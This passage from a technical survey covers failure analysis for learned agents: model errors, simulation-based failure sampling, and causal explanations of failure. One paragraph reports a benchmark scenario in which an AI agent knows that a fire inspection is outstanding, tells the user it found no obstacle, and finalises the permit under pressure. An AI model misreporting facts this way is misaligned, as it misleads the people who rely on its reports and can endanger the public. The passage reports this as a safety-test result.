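where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. For H = 50 and ε′ = 0.05, the first factor is already a million. This is a sufficient number, and fewer visits may do in practice, but graphs fitted to a modest set of recordings will rarely come close.

Written models have errors too. Gross models daily platelet demand with a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of independent events, and cuts it off at 20 units. On Wednesdays, when average demand is 8, the probability that demand exceeds 20 is about 0.00009. Over the 100 days that the 200 steps represent, the cut-off can change the stockout probability by at most about 0.0015, so the policy's 0.029 remains safely below the bound of 0.05. An error in the average matters far more. If the true Wednesday average were 8.4, the total variation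 distance between the modeled and true demand distributions on that one day would be about 0.056, which is more than the margin of 0.021. The calculation would then no longer be a proof that the policy meets the bound, although the policy might still meet it.

An engineer who knows roughly how wrong a probability may be can put a range into the model. Volk and colleagues show how to do this in Storm with interval decision processes. If the robot's crash probability in the aisle is between 0.06 and 0.10, the waiting robot's total is between 0.13 and 0.15, which violates the 5% bound across the whole range. The total for the robot that crosses at once is between 0.035 and 0.055, so it may or may not violate the bound. At the low end of the range, the three-trace counterexample has a probability of only 0.049, so the engineer has to add a fourth trace.

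### Memory and hidden state

A model whose probabilities are all accurate can still be wrong if its states leave something out. Suppose that every robot at the junction waits exactly ten steps, and that at the tenth step a forklift hits one in five of them while the others get through. An engineer who counts transitions over many runs will find that 2% of the waiting steps end in a crash, 8% in safety and 90% in more waiting, which exactly matches the waiting row of the robot's table.

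The chain built from these counts gives the correct overall crash probability of 0.14. But it gives a probability of 0.059 for a crash within three steps, when the true value is 0.04. Checking the chain against a 5% limit on these crashes would therefore wrongly show a violation. Its smallest counterexample also contains crashes on the first and second steps of waiting, which never happen. To fix these errors, the state has to include how long the robot has waited. More data would not help, because the counts are already right.

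COOL-MC requires a policy that chooses its action from the current state alone. If a policy has a memory with few possible values, the engineer can make that memory part of the state. Goodall and Belardinelli use the same approach for requirements that refer to the past, in environments small enough for tables. A small automaton tracks the requirement, and each state of the combined model pairs an environment state with an automaton state. The combined model can be much larger than the original. In a submarine game, one rule requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its automaton has 31 states, so the combined model could be 31 times as large. For this game, Goodall and Belardinelli train a recurrent network instead of building the combined model. The network predicts violations from its own summary of the past, a list of real numbers that it carries from step to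 step. If a policy relies on such a network, its memory may never repeat, and its chain would then grow with every step.

A model can include facts about the environment that the agent can't observe. For example, a robot that can't see a forklift still has a well-defined crash probability, provided that the model includes the forklift and the policy's input leaves it out. Storm also supports partially observable decision processes, which represent hidden facts directly. Building a model from recordings is risky because they usually contain only what the agent observed.

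Agents built on language models have both problems. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), the language model acts as a memoryless policy that takes a description of the current state as a prompt and outputs an action. The tool builds only the reachable states and fixes the random seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same output. This makes the chain well defined, but an agent that samples a new output for each prompt in use has a different chain and may have a very different risk, as in *Crazy Climber*.

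Most deployed agents also read their own earlier messages and the results of their tool calls. A state that contained the whole transcript would satisfy the Markov assumption but would hardly ever occur twice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and checking such agents, describes ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain from observed runs and issues warnings with statistical bounds on the error. Such bounds usually cover the error from seeing too few runs, but they don't cover the error from a state description that omits something the agent remembers, as in the forklift example.

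## Selecting failure traces by simulation when no exact model exists

Many learned agents have a simulator but no model that a program could check. An engineer can run the policy in the simulator as often as her computing resources allow and keep the runs that fail. For the warehouse robot, 1,000 runs would give about 140 crashes, roughly 100 at the junction and 40 in the aisle. She would see that most crashes happen at the junction, which she could not see from the smallest counterexample.

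This works because the robot crashes often. A good autopilot may fail once in a million runs, so a thousand runs will probably show no failures. Researchers have therefore developed ways to steer a simulation towards failure, and these methods differ in which failures they return.

### Three tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat the system under test as a black box, meaning that the tester can only feed it inputs and watch what happens. The inputs are disturbances, a word for everything random in the agent's surroundings, such as sensor errors, wind or the behaviour of other drivers. A complete list of disturbances x determines one run f(x). A density p(x), which comes from data or from experts, describes how likely each list is. The survey separates three tasks:

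- Falsification looks for any x for which f(x) fails.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing x with the greatest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation computes the average, under p, of an indicator that is 1 if f(x) fails and 0 if it does not.

As with Markov chains, a single failing run seldom refutes a 5% bound on the failure probability, but an estimate of that probability can refute it statistically. If 140 of 1,000 robot runs crash, the estimate is 0.14 with a 95% margin of error of about 0.022, so the whole interval is far above 0.05.

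The evidence consists of all 1,000 runs, because the same 140 crashes in 10,000 runs would give an estimate of 0.014, and the robot would comply. In a counterexample set, the failures alone prove the violation because the model gives the probability of each trace.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, point out that a program which estimates the failure probability can also perform the other two tasks. It has to generate failures to make its estimate, and the most likely of these is the answer to the second task. A program that performs the other two tasks doesn't necessarily estimate the failure probability, as the oldest method below shows.

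### Training an adversary to find the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing performs the second task with reinforcement learning. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They left the system under test as it was and trained a second agent, the adversary, to choose the disturbances. The adversary receives

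- log p(xₜ|sₜ) at each step, where xₜ is the disturbance it chose in state sₜ
- a fixed bonus R at the end, if the run has failed
- −d at the end, if the run has not failed, where d measures how far it was from failing (for aircraft, how far apart they stayed).

The logarithms sum to the run's log-likelihood. Each transition in the shortest-path search for Markov chains had the length −log P, so the adversary is also looking for the shortest path to a failure, and its search is the simulation counterpart of the search for the strongest evidence.

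The bonus R must be large enough that the adversary earns more from a crash than from a safe run. The robot's aisle crash earns the adversary R − 3.219, while the most probable safe run, which also goes through the aisle, earns −0.777 − d. The crash therefore earns more only if R + d is greater than 2.442.

The collision-avoidance software was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the adversary could neither see the state nor set the disturbances directly. Lee and colleagues instead had the adversary choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The simulator then returned the likelihood of each step, the distance from failure and whether a failure had occurred. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same failure, which makes it easier to investigate.

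The adversary tends to end up with one kind of failure because every failure earns the same bonus, whatever its kind. Once it has found one, it can increase its reward only by making the run more likely. For the robot, a perfect adversary would return the aisle crash, and would return it again if given more computing time.

Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which runs two systems side by side and looks for the most likely run in which one fails and the other doesn't. Given the waiting robot and the crossing robot, it would skip the aisle crash, since both robots crash there, and return a crash at the junction. The junction is the right place to look, but the method needs a second policy for comparison and still returns only a single run.

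### When every single run has probability zero

Each of the robot's runs has a nonzero probability because each step has only a few possible outcomes. In most simulators, a disturbance is a real number, such as a sensor error of 0.1372… metres, and any exact value has probability zero. Any exact run therefore also has probability zero, as does any list of runs, even an infinite one. No such list can have a total probability above 5%, so there are no counterexample sets like those that model checkers produce.

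The function p(x) is a density, so it gives a probability only when integrated over a region. The ranking of runs by density depends on the coordinates, so "the most likely failure" is less well defined than it sounds.

Suppose that sensor errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. One crash results from two errors of two standard deviations each, and another from five errors of one standard deviation each. If errors are measured in metres, the longer crash has a density about 285 times as high as the shorter one. Switching to centimetres divides each crash's density by 100 for every error, so the shorter crash then has a density about 3,500 times as high as the longer one, even though nothing about the robot has changed.

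If all runs have the same length, a change of units affects them all equally. Other changes of coordinates still alter the ranking. Take a random delay whose logarithm has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Measured in seconds, its density peaks at 0.37 seconds. If the modeller records the logarithm of the delay, the peak is at 1 second. An adversary looking for the likeliest dangerous delay could return either, depending on how someone wrote the simulator. (Seeds don't settle the matter. They are all equally probable, so the ranking comes entirely from the densities that the simulator reports.)

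The densest failure can also be very unlike the failures that occur. If a run contains 1,200 independent normal errors, the densest crash has zero for every error that doesn't contribute to it. Real runs are noisy, so one that clean will never happen. An engineer may still like to see it, since it shows only the errors that matter.

Probabilities therefore apply to regions, or groups of traces, rather than to one exact crash. For example, "the robot crashes at the junction" and "the robot crashes after more than six steps of waiting" each have a probability that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. When a run depends on only a few numbers, researchers can map the failing region directly. Moss and colleagues did this for a neural network that detects runways, with the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway as the only two inputs. They fitted a statistical model that predicts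 from past simulations where the network will fail. They chose each new simulation to explore an uncertain area, refine the boundary between failure and success, or sample a likely part of the predicted failure region. They then estimated the failure probability from the fitted model, which is quick to evaluate but can miss a failing region that no simulation has reached.

### Drawing failures in proportion to their probability

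With hundreds of disturbances per run nobody can draw such a map, but it is still possible to sample from it. The failure distribution is the distribution of runs given that they fail. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write it as

p(τ | failure) = p(τ) · 1{τ fails} / μ,

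where τ is a run, the indicator 1{…} is 1 for failing runs and 0 for others, and μ is the total failure probability. Safe runs drop out, and failing runs keep their relative probabilities. A group of failures therefore appears in a sample as often as its share of the failure mass, whatever the coordinates. For the robot, the ways of choosing crashes compare as follows:

| What the engineer sees | Aisle | Junction |
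|---|---|---|
| The single most likely crash | 100% | 0% |
| The smallest counterexample, by probability | 68% | 32% |
| A sample from the failure distribution, on average | 29% | 71% |

In the sample, the robot waits ten steps on average before a junction crash, whereas both junction crashes in the smallest counterexample happen within two steps of waiting.

The simplest way to sample from the failure distribution is to run the policy and throw away the safe runs. This is Monte Carlo sampling, and its only error comes from chance. With 140 crashes, the junction's share is 71%, give or take 7.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If the engineer reads only 20 crashes, the margin is about 20 points. She would probably still conclude that the junction is the bigger problem, but she could not say by how much.

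Rare kinds of failure require more runs. If a kind of failure has probability 0.001 per run, the chance of missing it in n runs is 0.999ⁿ, so about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating its probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes around 100 occurrences, and so around 100,000 runs.

Well-designed systems fail so rarely that collecting failures by simulation soon becomes impractical. In one test case, a simulated lunar lander missed its landing pad with a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Collecting about a thousand failures took two billion simulations, or 520 days on a single processor core.

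### Simulating a more dangerous world and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent by drawing the disturbances from another distribution, called the proposal, and then corrects for the change. Each run gets the weight

w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ),

where p is its true probability (or density) and q is its probability under the proposal. The estimate of μ is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the number of all runs.

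Suppose the engineer raises the robot's crash probability in the aisle from 0.08 to 0.80. At the junction, she swaps the probabilities of crashing and reaching safety, so that each step of waiting ends in a crash with probability 0.08 instead of 0.02. Now 80% of all runs crash:

| Place | Crashes in 1,000 modified runs | Weight of each | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 400 | 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10 | 40 |
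| Junction | 400 | 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25 | 100 |

Counting the crashes without weights would make the two places look equally dangerous. Weighting them restores the true ratio and gives the right total, 140 / 1,000 = 0.14. The method also makes better use of the runs, reducing the margin of error for the junction's share from 7.5 points to about 2.8. To show typical crashes, the engineer would pick from the 800 crashes with probabilities proportional to their weights.

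The best possible proposal is the failure distribution itself. Every simulated run then fails and has the same weight, μ, so a single run would give the exact answer. For a Markov chain, one gets it by changing each transition probability to

q(s,s′) = P(s,s′) · pₛ′ / pₛ,

where pₛ is the probability of failure from state s. The robot would then enter the junction with probability 0.5 · 0.2 / 0.14 = 0.71, always crash in the aisle, and crash at the junction with probability 0.1 per step. Of course, anyone who knows every pₛ has no need to sample. But the formula shows that a good proposal doesn't have to plan a whole run at once. It only has to choose each disturbance according to the current state (including the time left, if there is a limit).

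Delecki and colleagues build such a state-dependent proposal with a method they call SPAIS. A neural network takes the state and outputs a normal distribution over the next disturbance. The policy and the environment's dynamics are the same in both simulations, so they cancel out of the weight, which becomes a product of one ratio per step:

w(τ) = Π d(xₜ|sₜ) / q(xₜ|sₜ).

Here d is the true distribution of the disturbances. Training begins with q close to d and repeats four steps:

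1. Simulate a batch of new runs with the current proposal, and store their weights and outcomes.
2. Compare each new run with one from a retained set. The comparison uses weights that give partial credit to near failures, since at first there may be no real ones.
3. Replace the retained run with probability min(1, new weight / old weight).
4. Adjust the network so that the disturbances in the retained runs become more probable.

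The final estimate uses the ordinary weights and counts only real failures. Delecki and colleagues gave each method 50,000 simulations per trial and averaged the error over ten trials. One of the other methods they tested was the cross-entropy method, which also adjusts a proposal each round but here used the same distribution in every state.

| System | Failure probability | Error, Monte Carlo | Error, cross-entropy | Error, SPAIS |
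|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.0000196 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.0000590 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.0000223 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.0000659 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Each "true" probability is an estimate from ten million simulations. For the pendulum, only about 200 of these ended in failure, which gives the estimate a relative standard error of 7%, so SPAIS was about as accurate as this test could show.

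Agreement between repeated trials is not evidence that a search has found every kind of failure, because the trials can share the same bias. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy proposal learned to push it in only one direction and so missed about half of the failure probability. The results of the ten trials still had a spread of only about five percentage points.

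### Generating failures with a diffusion model

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent two very different disturbances in the same state. Diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, are more flexible. Training gradually adds noise to each example, and the network learns to remove it step by step. The trained network can then turn pure noise into new examples.

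Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train such a network to generate complete lists of disturbances. The network also takes a target for the run's robustness, a number that measures how far the run stays from failure. Their method, DiFS, works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 lists of disturbances from the true distribution, simulate them and record their robustness. Train the network on the results.
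2. Set a threshold at the median robustness. (For the F-16, it is the value that the worst 30% reach.)
3. Generate 10,000 new lists, with targets spread evenly between the threshold and failure, and simulate them to find their actual robustness.
4. Lower the threshold in the same way using the new batch. Add the batch to the data and retrain the network on the lists below the previous threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

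The five test systems differed in the number of disturbances per run: two in a toy problem, 96 for a car at an intersection, 100 for a pendulum, 400 for the lunar lander, and 1,200 for the F-16 autopilot, which received six distorted readings at each of 200 steps. DiFS used at most 100,000 simulations per system, while Monte Carlo sampling needed two billion for the lander.

Delecki and colleagues compared 1,000 generated runs with 1,000 true failures from the long Monte Carlo simulations. Around each true failure, they drew a neighbourhood that extended to its fifth-nearest true failure. Coverage is the fraction of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated run. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated run falls into, scaled so that a sampler matching the true failure distribution scores about 1.

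| System | Method | Density | Coverage | Generated runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 0.65 | 0.88 | 67% |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.11 | 0.03 | 91% |
| | Cross-entropy | none | none | 0% |
| F-16 | DiFS | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69% |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.16 | 0.002 | 41% |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.74 | 0.34 | 42% |

On the lander, nine out of ten of the adversary's runs failed, but they resembled only 3% of the true failures, as one would expect from a search for a single optimum. DiFS did better on both similarity scores in all five systems.

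Even a perfect sampler would reach a coverage of only about 0.97 in this test. There is a chance of about (1/2)⁵, or 3%, that the five runs nearest to a true failure are all true failures too, which leaves none of the sampler's runs in that neighbourhood. The F-16 result is therefore as good as possible, while the lander result falls somewhat short.

High coverage doesn't show that the kinds of failure appear in the right proportions. Suppose two kinds have true shares of 71% and 29%, like the robot's crashes, and a sampler returns them in equal numbers. Its expected coverage would still be about 0.95, because a neighbourhood counts as covered if it contains just one generated run. DiFS also retrains on its own output without importance weights, so an error in one round can carry over into the next. An engineer who wants the shares as well as the kinds should check them with weighted or plain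 simulation.

The toy problem has no controller, and the controllers in the other four systems follow hand-written rules. The method doesn't use the controller's internals, so it could in principle be applied to a neural policy, but the experiments don't show how well it would work on one.

### Failures at an intersection

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) applied the same approach to a car crossing an intersection while a second car arrives from the north, south, east or west. About 800 million Monte Carlo simulations over three weeks produced between 1,017 and 1,892 true collisions for each direction.

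Wang and colleagues first trained one diffusion model for all four directions. Collisions with cars from the north were much more frequent and soon dominated the training data, so the model failed to capture the other kinds. A faithful sampler should return more of the frequent kind without losing the rare ones. The researchers then trained a separate model for each direction. This keeps the rare kinds, but the models no longer show how common collisions from each direction are. To recover those frequencies, an engineer would have to weight each model's results by the collision probability for its direction.

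A car needs such samples in a fraction of a second, so each model's 1,000 noise-removal steps were compressed into one. This cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. But for cars from the north, coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20, while the share of samples that ended in a collision rose from 0.5% to 2.3%. The fast model had concentrated on a few likely collisions, much as an optimiser does.

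The car then used the samples to plan a path away from possible collisions. It had 11 collisions in 130,000 simulations, compared with 29 for the original controller. Both controllers failed to reach their destination in time in about 86% of runs, so neither drives well yet. The collision rates reported for the original controller also seem inconsistent. Its 29 collisions come to 223 per million runs, but the Monte Carlo simulations with the same controller yielded only about six per million. Wang and colleagues may have kept only some of the collisions they found in the Monte Carlo simulations, which could explain the difference.

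### Sorting recorded failures into kinds

A sample of several hundred failures, like a long counterexample set, is too long to read. With an exact model, a program can group traces by their route through the model's states. Camera recordings have no such states, so grouping them requires another method.

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, use language models to group failures. A model that can process images takes selected frames from around each failure and generates a probable cause. A second model sorts these explanations into named groups several times, merges the results into one list and assigns each recording to the groups that fit. A group's frequency is its share of the recorded failures. If the recordings are a fair sample of all failures, multiplying this share by the overall failure probability gives the group's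 mass. For the robot, the mass of the junction failures is 0.71 · 0.14 ≈ 0.10.

They tested the method on 100 videos of a simulated robot failing at ten kitchen tasks, for which experts had already defined eight kinds of failure. The groups covered all eight kinds, as scored by a language model. The explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of cases, also as scored by a language model, and in 57% of cases on recordings of a real robot.

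Labelling errors distort the shares. If a program mislabelled 15% of the robot's aisle crashes as junction crashes and 15% of its junction crashes as aisle crashes, the junction's measured share would be 65% instead of 71%. This error is nearly as large as the sampling error from 140 crashes, and more runs would not reduce it.

The groups were still useful for repairs. Gupta and colleagues used them to decide where a navigating robot needed more training data, for example near blank walls and thin objects. After training on 40,000 extra samples from such places, the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34%. The comparison doesn't show how much the groups contributed, because collecting data wherever the robot had collided might have worked as well.

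They acknowledge that there is no single correct set of groups and that the models may write explanations that are plausible but wrong. For example, "The robot misjudged a glass door" is a guess about why a failure happened, and grouping it with a hundred similar guesses doesn't test whether it is right.

### Why shares in a test suite are not probabilities

Tests of language-model agents also produce failure traces, consisting of messages and tool calls. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) generated 1,072 scenarios and ran 12 agents through each twice, once with a prompt that stressed trust and once with a prompt that warned of risks. A language model judged 47.1% of the episodes unsafe on average.

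Such agents may act unsafely at a rate other than 47% in the tasks they do for their users. To cover every kind of risk, the testers included exactly 67 scenarios for each of 16 kinds, and ordinary work will have very different proportions. In every episode, another language model also put pressure on the agent. Jia and colleagues say that tests in real environments remain necessary.

The robot example shows how much the mix of starting places matters. If a test suite started 900 runs in the aisle and 100 at the junction, it would produce about 72 aisle crashes and 20 junction crashes. The junction's share of crashes would be 22% instead of 71%, although the robot's behaviour in each place would be unchanged.

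A test suite is in effect a proposal distribution q, and importance weights can correct for it. The robot actually enters each place half the time, so an aisle run gets the weight 0.5 / 0.9 and a junction run 0.5 / 0.1. The weighted crash counts are 40 and 100, which are the correct values. For language agents, q is known because the testers chose it, but nobody has a good estimate of p, how often users bring about each situation. Until someone measures p, the rates within a category (such as 77.9% for scenarios with misleading information) are more informative than the category's share of all failures.

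The categories are also assigned when the scenarios are designed, before any agent has acted. In one scenario about misleading information, an agent had to prepare a building permit for completion. A summary listed all inspections as passed, but the agent found in the original records that a fire inspection was still outstanding. It then reported that it had found no obstacle and, after more pressure from the user, finalised the permit. The suite classifies this as a failure to deal with misleading information, although the agent had the correct information by the end of its first turn. An engineer who grouped episodes by what happened in them might put this one with cases where an agent gives way to pressure.

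## What it means for a behaviour to drive the probability of failure

An engineer who has grouped the robot's crashes knows that 71% of them happen at the junction, but she may still not know what to change. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) argues that, in model checking generally, a counterexample justifies the claim that a system breaks its requirement, but the engineer usually still doesn't understand why.

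When people say that a behaviour "drives" the failures, they may mean any of three things:

- The behaviour has a large share of the failure mass. Crashes at the junction account for 0.10 of the robot's 0.14.
- The behaviour raises the probability of failure. A robot that reaches the junction crashes with probability 0.20, compared with 0.14 over all runs.
- The behaviour is a choice whose replacement would lower the probability of failure. If the robot crossed at once instead of waiting, its failure probability would be 0.045.

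Only a choice of the last kind is a driver, because only there does the engineer gain something by changing the policy. The three meanings are easy to confuse because they all point to the junction in the robot's warehouse. In slightly different warehouses they don't:

| Warehouse | Junction's share of failure mass | Failure probability at the junction | Failure probability overall | Overall, if the robot crosses at once |
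|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 71% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| Crossing also crashes with probability 0.20 | 71% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| The aisle crashes with probability 0.30 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.155 |
| 90% of runs enter the aisle | 22% | 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.073 |

If crossing is as dangerous as waiting, the junction still accounts for the same share of failures and still raises the risk, but the robot has no safer action there. If the aisle is very dangerous, reaching the junction lowers the probability of failure from 0.25 to 0.20. Waiting is still a driver in that case, and replacing it reduces the probability of failure by exactly as much as before.

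### From a set of traces to a driver

Someone who offers a counterexample set as an explanation of what the policy does wrong relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The traces in the set have a total probability above the bound.
2. What recurs in the set dominates all the failures.
3. What dominates the failures raises the risk of failure.
4. Changing it would lower the failure probability.

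The search guarantees the first premise, provided that the model is accurate.

The second premise is false for the robot, since the aisle dominates its three-trace set but not its failures. The engineer could have seen that the set was too small to show which location dominates. It leaves out crashes with a total probability of 0.081, and these could all be in the aisle or all at the junction. From the set alone, she can tell only that the aisle's share is between 29% and 86%, and the junction's between 14% and 71%. To be sure that the junction dominates, she needs junction traces whose probabilities add up to more than 0.07, half the total probability of failure. This takes the 12 most probable junction crashes, so the list must have 13 traces, including the aisle crash.

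The third premise confuses how dangerous a place is with how often the robot goes there. In the warehouse where 90% of runs enter the aisle, the aisle accounts for 78% of the crashes. But a robot in the aisle crashes with probability 0.08, which is less than the 0.092 for all robots. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(aisle | crash) / Pr(aisle) = Pr(crash | aisle) / Pr(crash),

so the aisle raises the risk only if it has a larger share of the crashes than of all runs. Here it has 78% of the crashes and 90% of the runs. A set of failure traces contains no safe runs, so the engineer can't make this comparison from the set alone. The start state is the extreme case, since it lies on every failure trace and on every safe run too.

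In the original warehouse, too, the most probable trace leads through the safer of the two places, with a risk of 0.08 against 0.20.

The fourth premise needs information that no failure trace contains. The junction raises the risk, but this counts against the policy only because crossing at once is safer. The waiting robot never crosses, so none of its runs, failed or safe, shows what crossing would have done. The first two warehouses in the table have the same induced Markov chain, with the same probability for every trace, but waiting is a driver in only one of them. A method that uses only the chain must give the same answer for both. This limit applies to trace sets of any length, trace groups, critical subsystems and simulations of the policy.

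### Why a trace's probability can't be divided into blame

It is tempting to look for the policy's part in a crash inside the trace's own probability, which is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Its logarithm is therefore a sum of two parts:

log Pr(trace) = Σ log π(a|s) + Σ log T(s,a,s′).

The first sum contains the policy's probabilities and the second contains the environment's. A deterministic policy gives its chosen action a probability of 1, and log 1 = 0, so the first sum is always 0. For the crash on the robot's first step of waiting, the second sum is −4.605. By this accounting, the policy contributes nothing to any crash, although changing it would remove two thirds of the failure probability.

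The split is no better at assigning blame when the policy is stochastic. Suppose the robot waits with probability 0.9 and crosses with probability 0.1 at each step. The policy's part is log 0.9 = −0.105 if the robot crashes while waiting on the first step, and log 0.1 = −2.303 if it crashes while crossing on the first step. Crossing is the safer action, but its number is 22 times as large in magnitude because the robot rarely chooses it. The policy's part measures only how unusual a choice was, but assigning blame requires knowing what would have happened after a different choice.

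### Every safe policy must depart from the set

The best argument for trace sets is the lemma that *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* uses in its search for bad choices. By this lemma, a deterministic policy that meets the bound must differ from the learned policy on at least one trace in any counterexample set.

The lemma holds for all safe policies, so any successful repair has to change at least one of the choices that the original policy makes on the traces in the set. The engineer can ignore repairs that only affect the policy's behaviour elsewhere.

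For the robot, this is enough to find the behaviour that drives the failure probability. Waiting at the junction is the only choice in the three traces with a real alternative. The lowest failure probability that any policy can reach is 0.045, so a safe policy exists, and by the lemma it can't simply wait there as the robot does. This works even though the aisle dominates the set, but the engineer has to solve the decision process to learn that a safe policy exists. In the warehouse where crossing is just as dangerous, no policy meets the bound, so the lemma implies nothing about any choice.

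When the traces contain more choices, the lemma no longer determines which one is at fault. In the paper's example, a robot moves on a grid of twelve cells and sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. It must avoid bad cells and stay on the grid with probability above 0.7. The learning algorithm first proposes a controller that always moves right. The counterexample is a single run in which four successful moves take the robot off the grid. This run has probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, far above the 0.3 that the requirement allows.

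The first three moves in that run are correct. The next controller the algorithm finds makes the same three moves, then goes up instead of right, and meets the requirement. The run alone does not show which of its four moves is wrong, so the algorithm needs a separate planner to determine what to do at each step.

A difference between the two policies may also be harmless. Suppose the warehouse robot's risk in the aisle is 0.08 whether it keeps left or right. If the learned policy keeps left and a safe policy keeps right, they differ on the aisle trace, but changing sides would prevent no crashes. Following up such a difference takes the learning algorithm some computing time, but an engineer who took it as an explanation would repair the wrong thing.

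The lemma also covers only deterministic policies. This is enough for finding a policy, because randomising can't improve an agent's best chance of staying safe, but many learned policies sample their actions. A robot that crosses with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise waits has a failure probability of about 0.049, which meets the bound, but it can still produce all three traces in the smallest counterexample. For stochastic policies, one can only conclude that a safe policy gives at least one trace in the set a lower probability.

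### States that raise the probability of failure

Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022) formally define the second meaning of "drive" in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*. They start from two principles in the philosophy of causation, that a cause comes before its effect and that it makes the effect more probable. Both the cause and the effect are sets of states, and there are two ways to apply the probability condition.

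A global probability-raising cause is a set C for which

Pr(◊failure | ◊C) > Pr(◊failure).

In other words, runs that visit C fail more often than runs in general. For a strict probability-raising cause, the inequality must hold separately for every state c in C, counting only the runs that reach c before any other state in C. Both definitions also exclude redundant states, which a run can reach only after visiting another state in C.

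In one of their examples, a run goes to state c₁ with probability 1/3 and then always fails. It goes to state c₂ with probability 1/3 and then fails with probability 1/4. It can also fail directly, with probability 1/12. The total failure probability is 1/2. The set {c₁, c₂} is a global cause because runs that visit either state fail with probability 5/8. But visiting c₂ halves the failure probability to 1/4, and the strict definition excludes c₂. A global cause can therefore contain a state that an engineer should want the agent to visit more often.

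In the robot's Markov chain, the strict causes are easy to find because the equations for the failure probability give a value pₛ for every state s. A state raises the probability if its pₛ is greater than the value at the start, 0.14. The junction does, at 0.20, but the aisle, at 0.08, does not. The two together are not even a global cause, because every run visits one of them.

Baier and colleagues also rate causes with measures from statistics. Recall is the probability that a failing run visited the cause before failing. For the junction it is 0.10 / 0.14, or 71%, equal to the junction's share of the failure mass. Precision is the probability that a run fails after visiting the cause, which is 0.20 for the junction. Because a state can score high on one measure and low on the other, they also use the f-score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is about 0.31 for the junction.

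For a decision process, the definition is stricter, because the inequality must hold under every policy that reaches the cause. By this standard, neither of the two places is a cause in the robot's decision process. The junction raises the risk if the robot waits (0.20 against 0.14) but lowers it if the robot crosses at once (0.01 against 0.045). The aisle raises the risk only if the robot crosses at once (0.08 against 0.045). An engineer studying one trained policy should therefore apply the definition to the chain that policy induces.

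Whether the policy samples its actions can change the answer too. In another of their examples, one action always leads to failure. The other leads half the time to a state c, from which the run fails with probability 1/2, and is otherwise safe. If the agent always takes the second action, c raises the failure probability from 1/4 to 1/2. If it tosses a coin between the two actions, its overall failure probability is 5/8 and c lowers it. (The paper prints this sum as 1/8, which is a slip.)

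All these comparisons are between runs of the same policy. *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) contrasts this with an approach to action causality that compares a policy that takes an action with one that doesn't. The engineer needs the second kind of comparison to find a driver. For the coin-tossing robot, the two give different answers. Once it has chosen to wait, it crashes with probability 0.02 + 0.90 · 0.027 ≈ 0.045. This is less than its overall failure probability of 0.054, because the aisle raises the overall figure. Within the same policy, waiting therefore doesn't raise the probability of a crash, but a robot that stopped waiting would meet the bound.

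The definitions differ in how hard they are to apply. For a Markov chain, checking whether a given set is a strict or global cause takes polynomial time, and so does finding the strict cause with the best recall. Finding the global cause with the best recall is NP-hard. For decision processes, the strict check still takes polynomial time, while the global check is in coNP, a class that includes problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

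### Responsibility scores on a counterexample

*Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (Debbi, 2016) works directly on the smallest counterexample and ranks the parts of the model that appear in it. A fact about a state, such as "the robot has not crashed" in the aisle, is critical if switching it would stop the counterexample from violating the bound, which is the same kind of test as in Debbi and Bourahla's method. A critical fact has responsibility 1. If the engineer would first have to switch k other facts to make a fact critical, its responsibility is 1/(k + 1), so a fact that matters only in combination with one other gets 1/2.

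Debbi then gives each action in each state a degree of blame. For every next state the action can lead to, the method multiplies that state's responsibility by the mass of the traces in the set that use this transition, then adds up the results.

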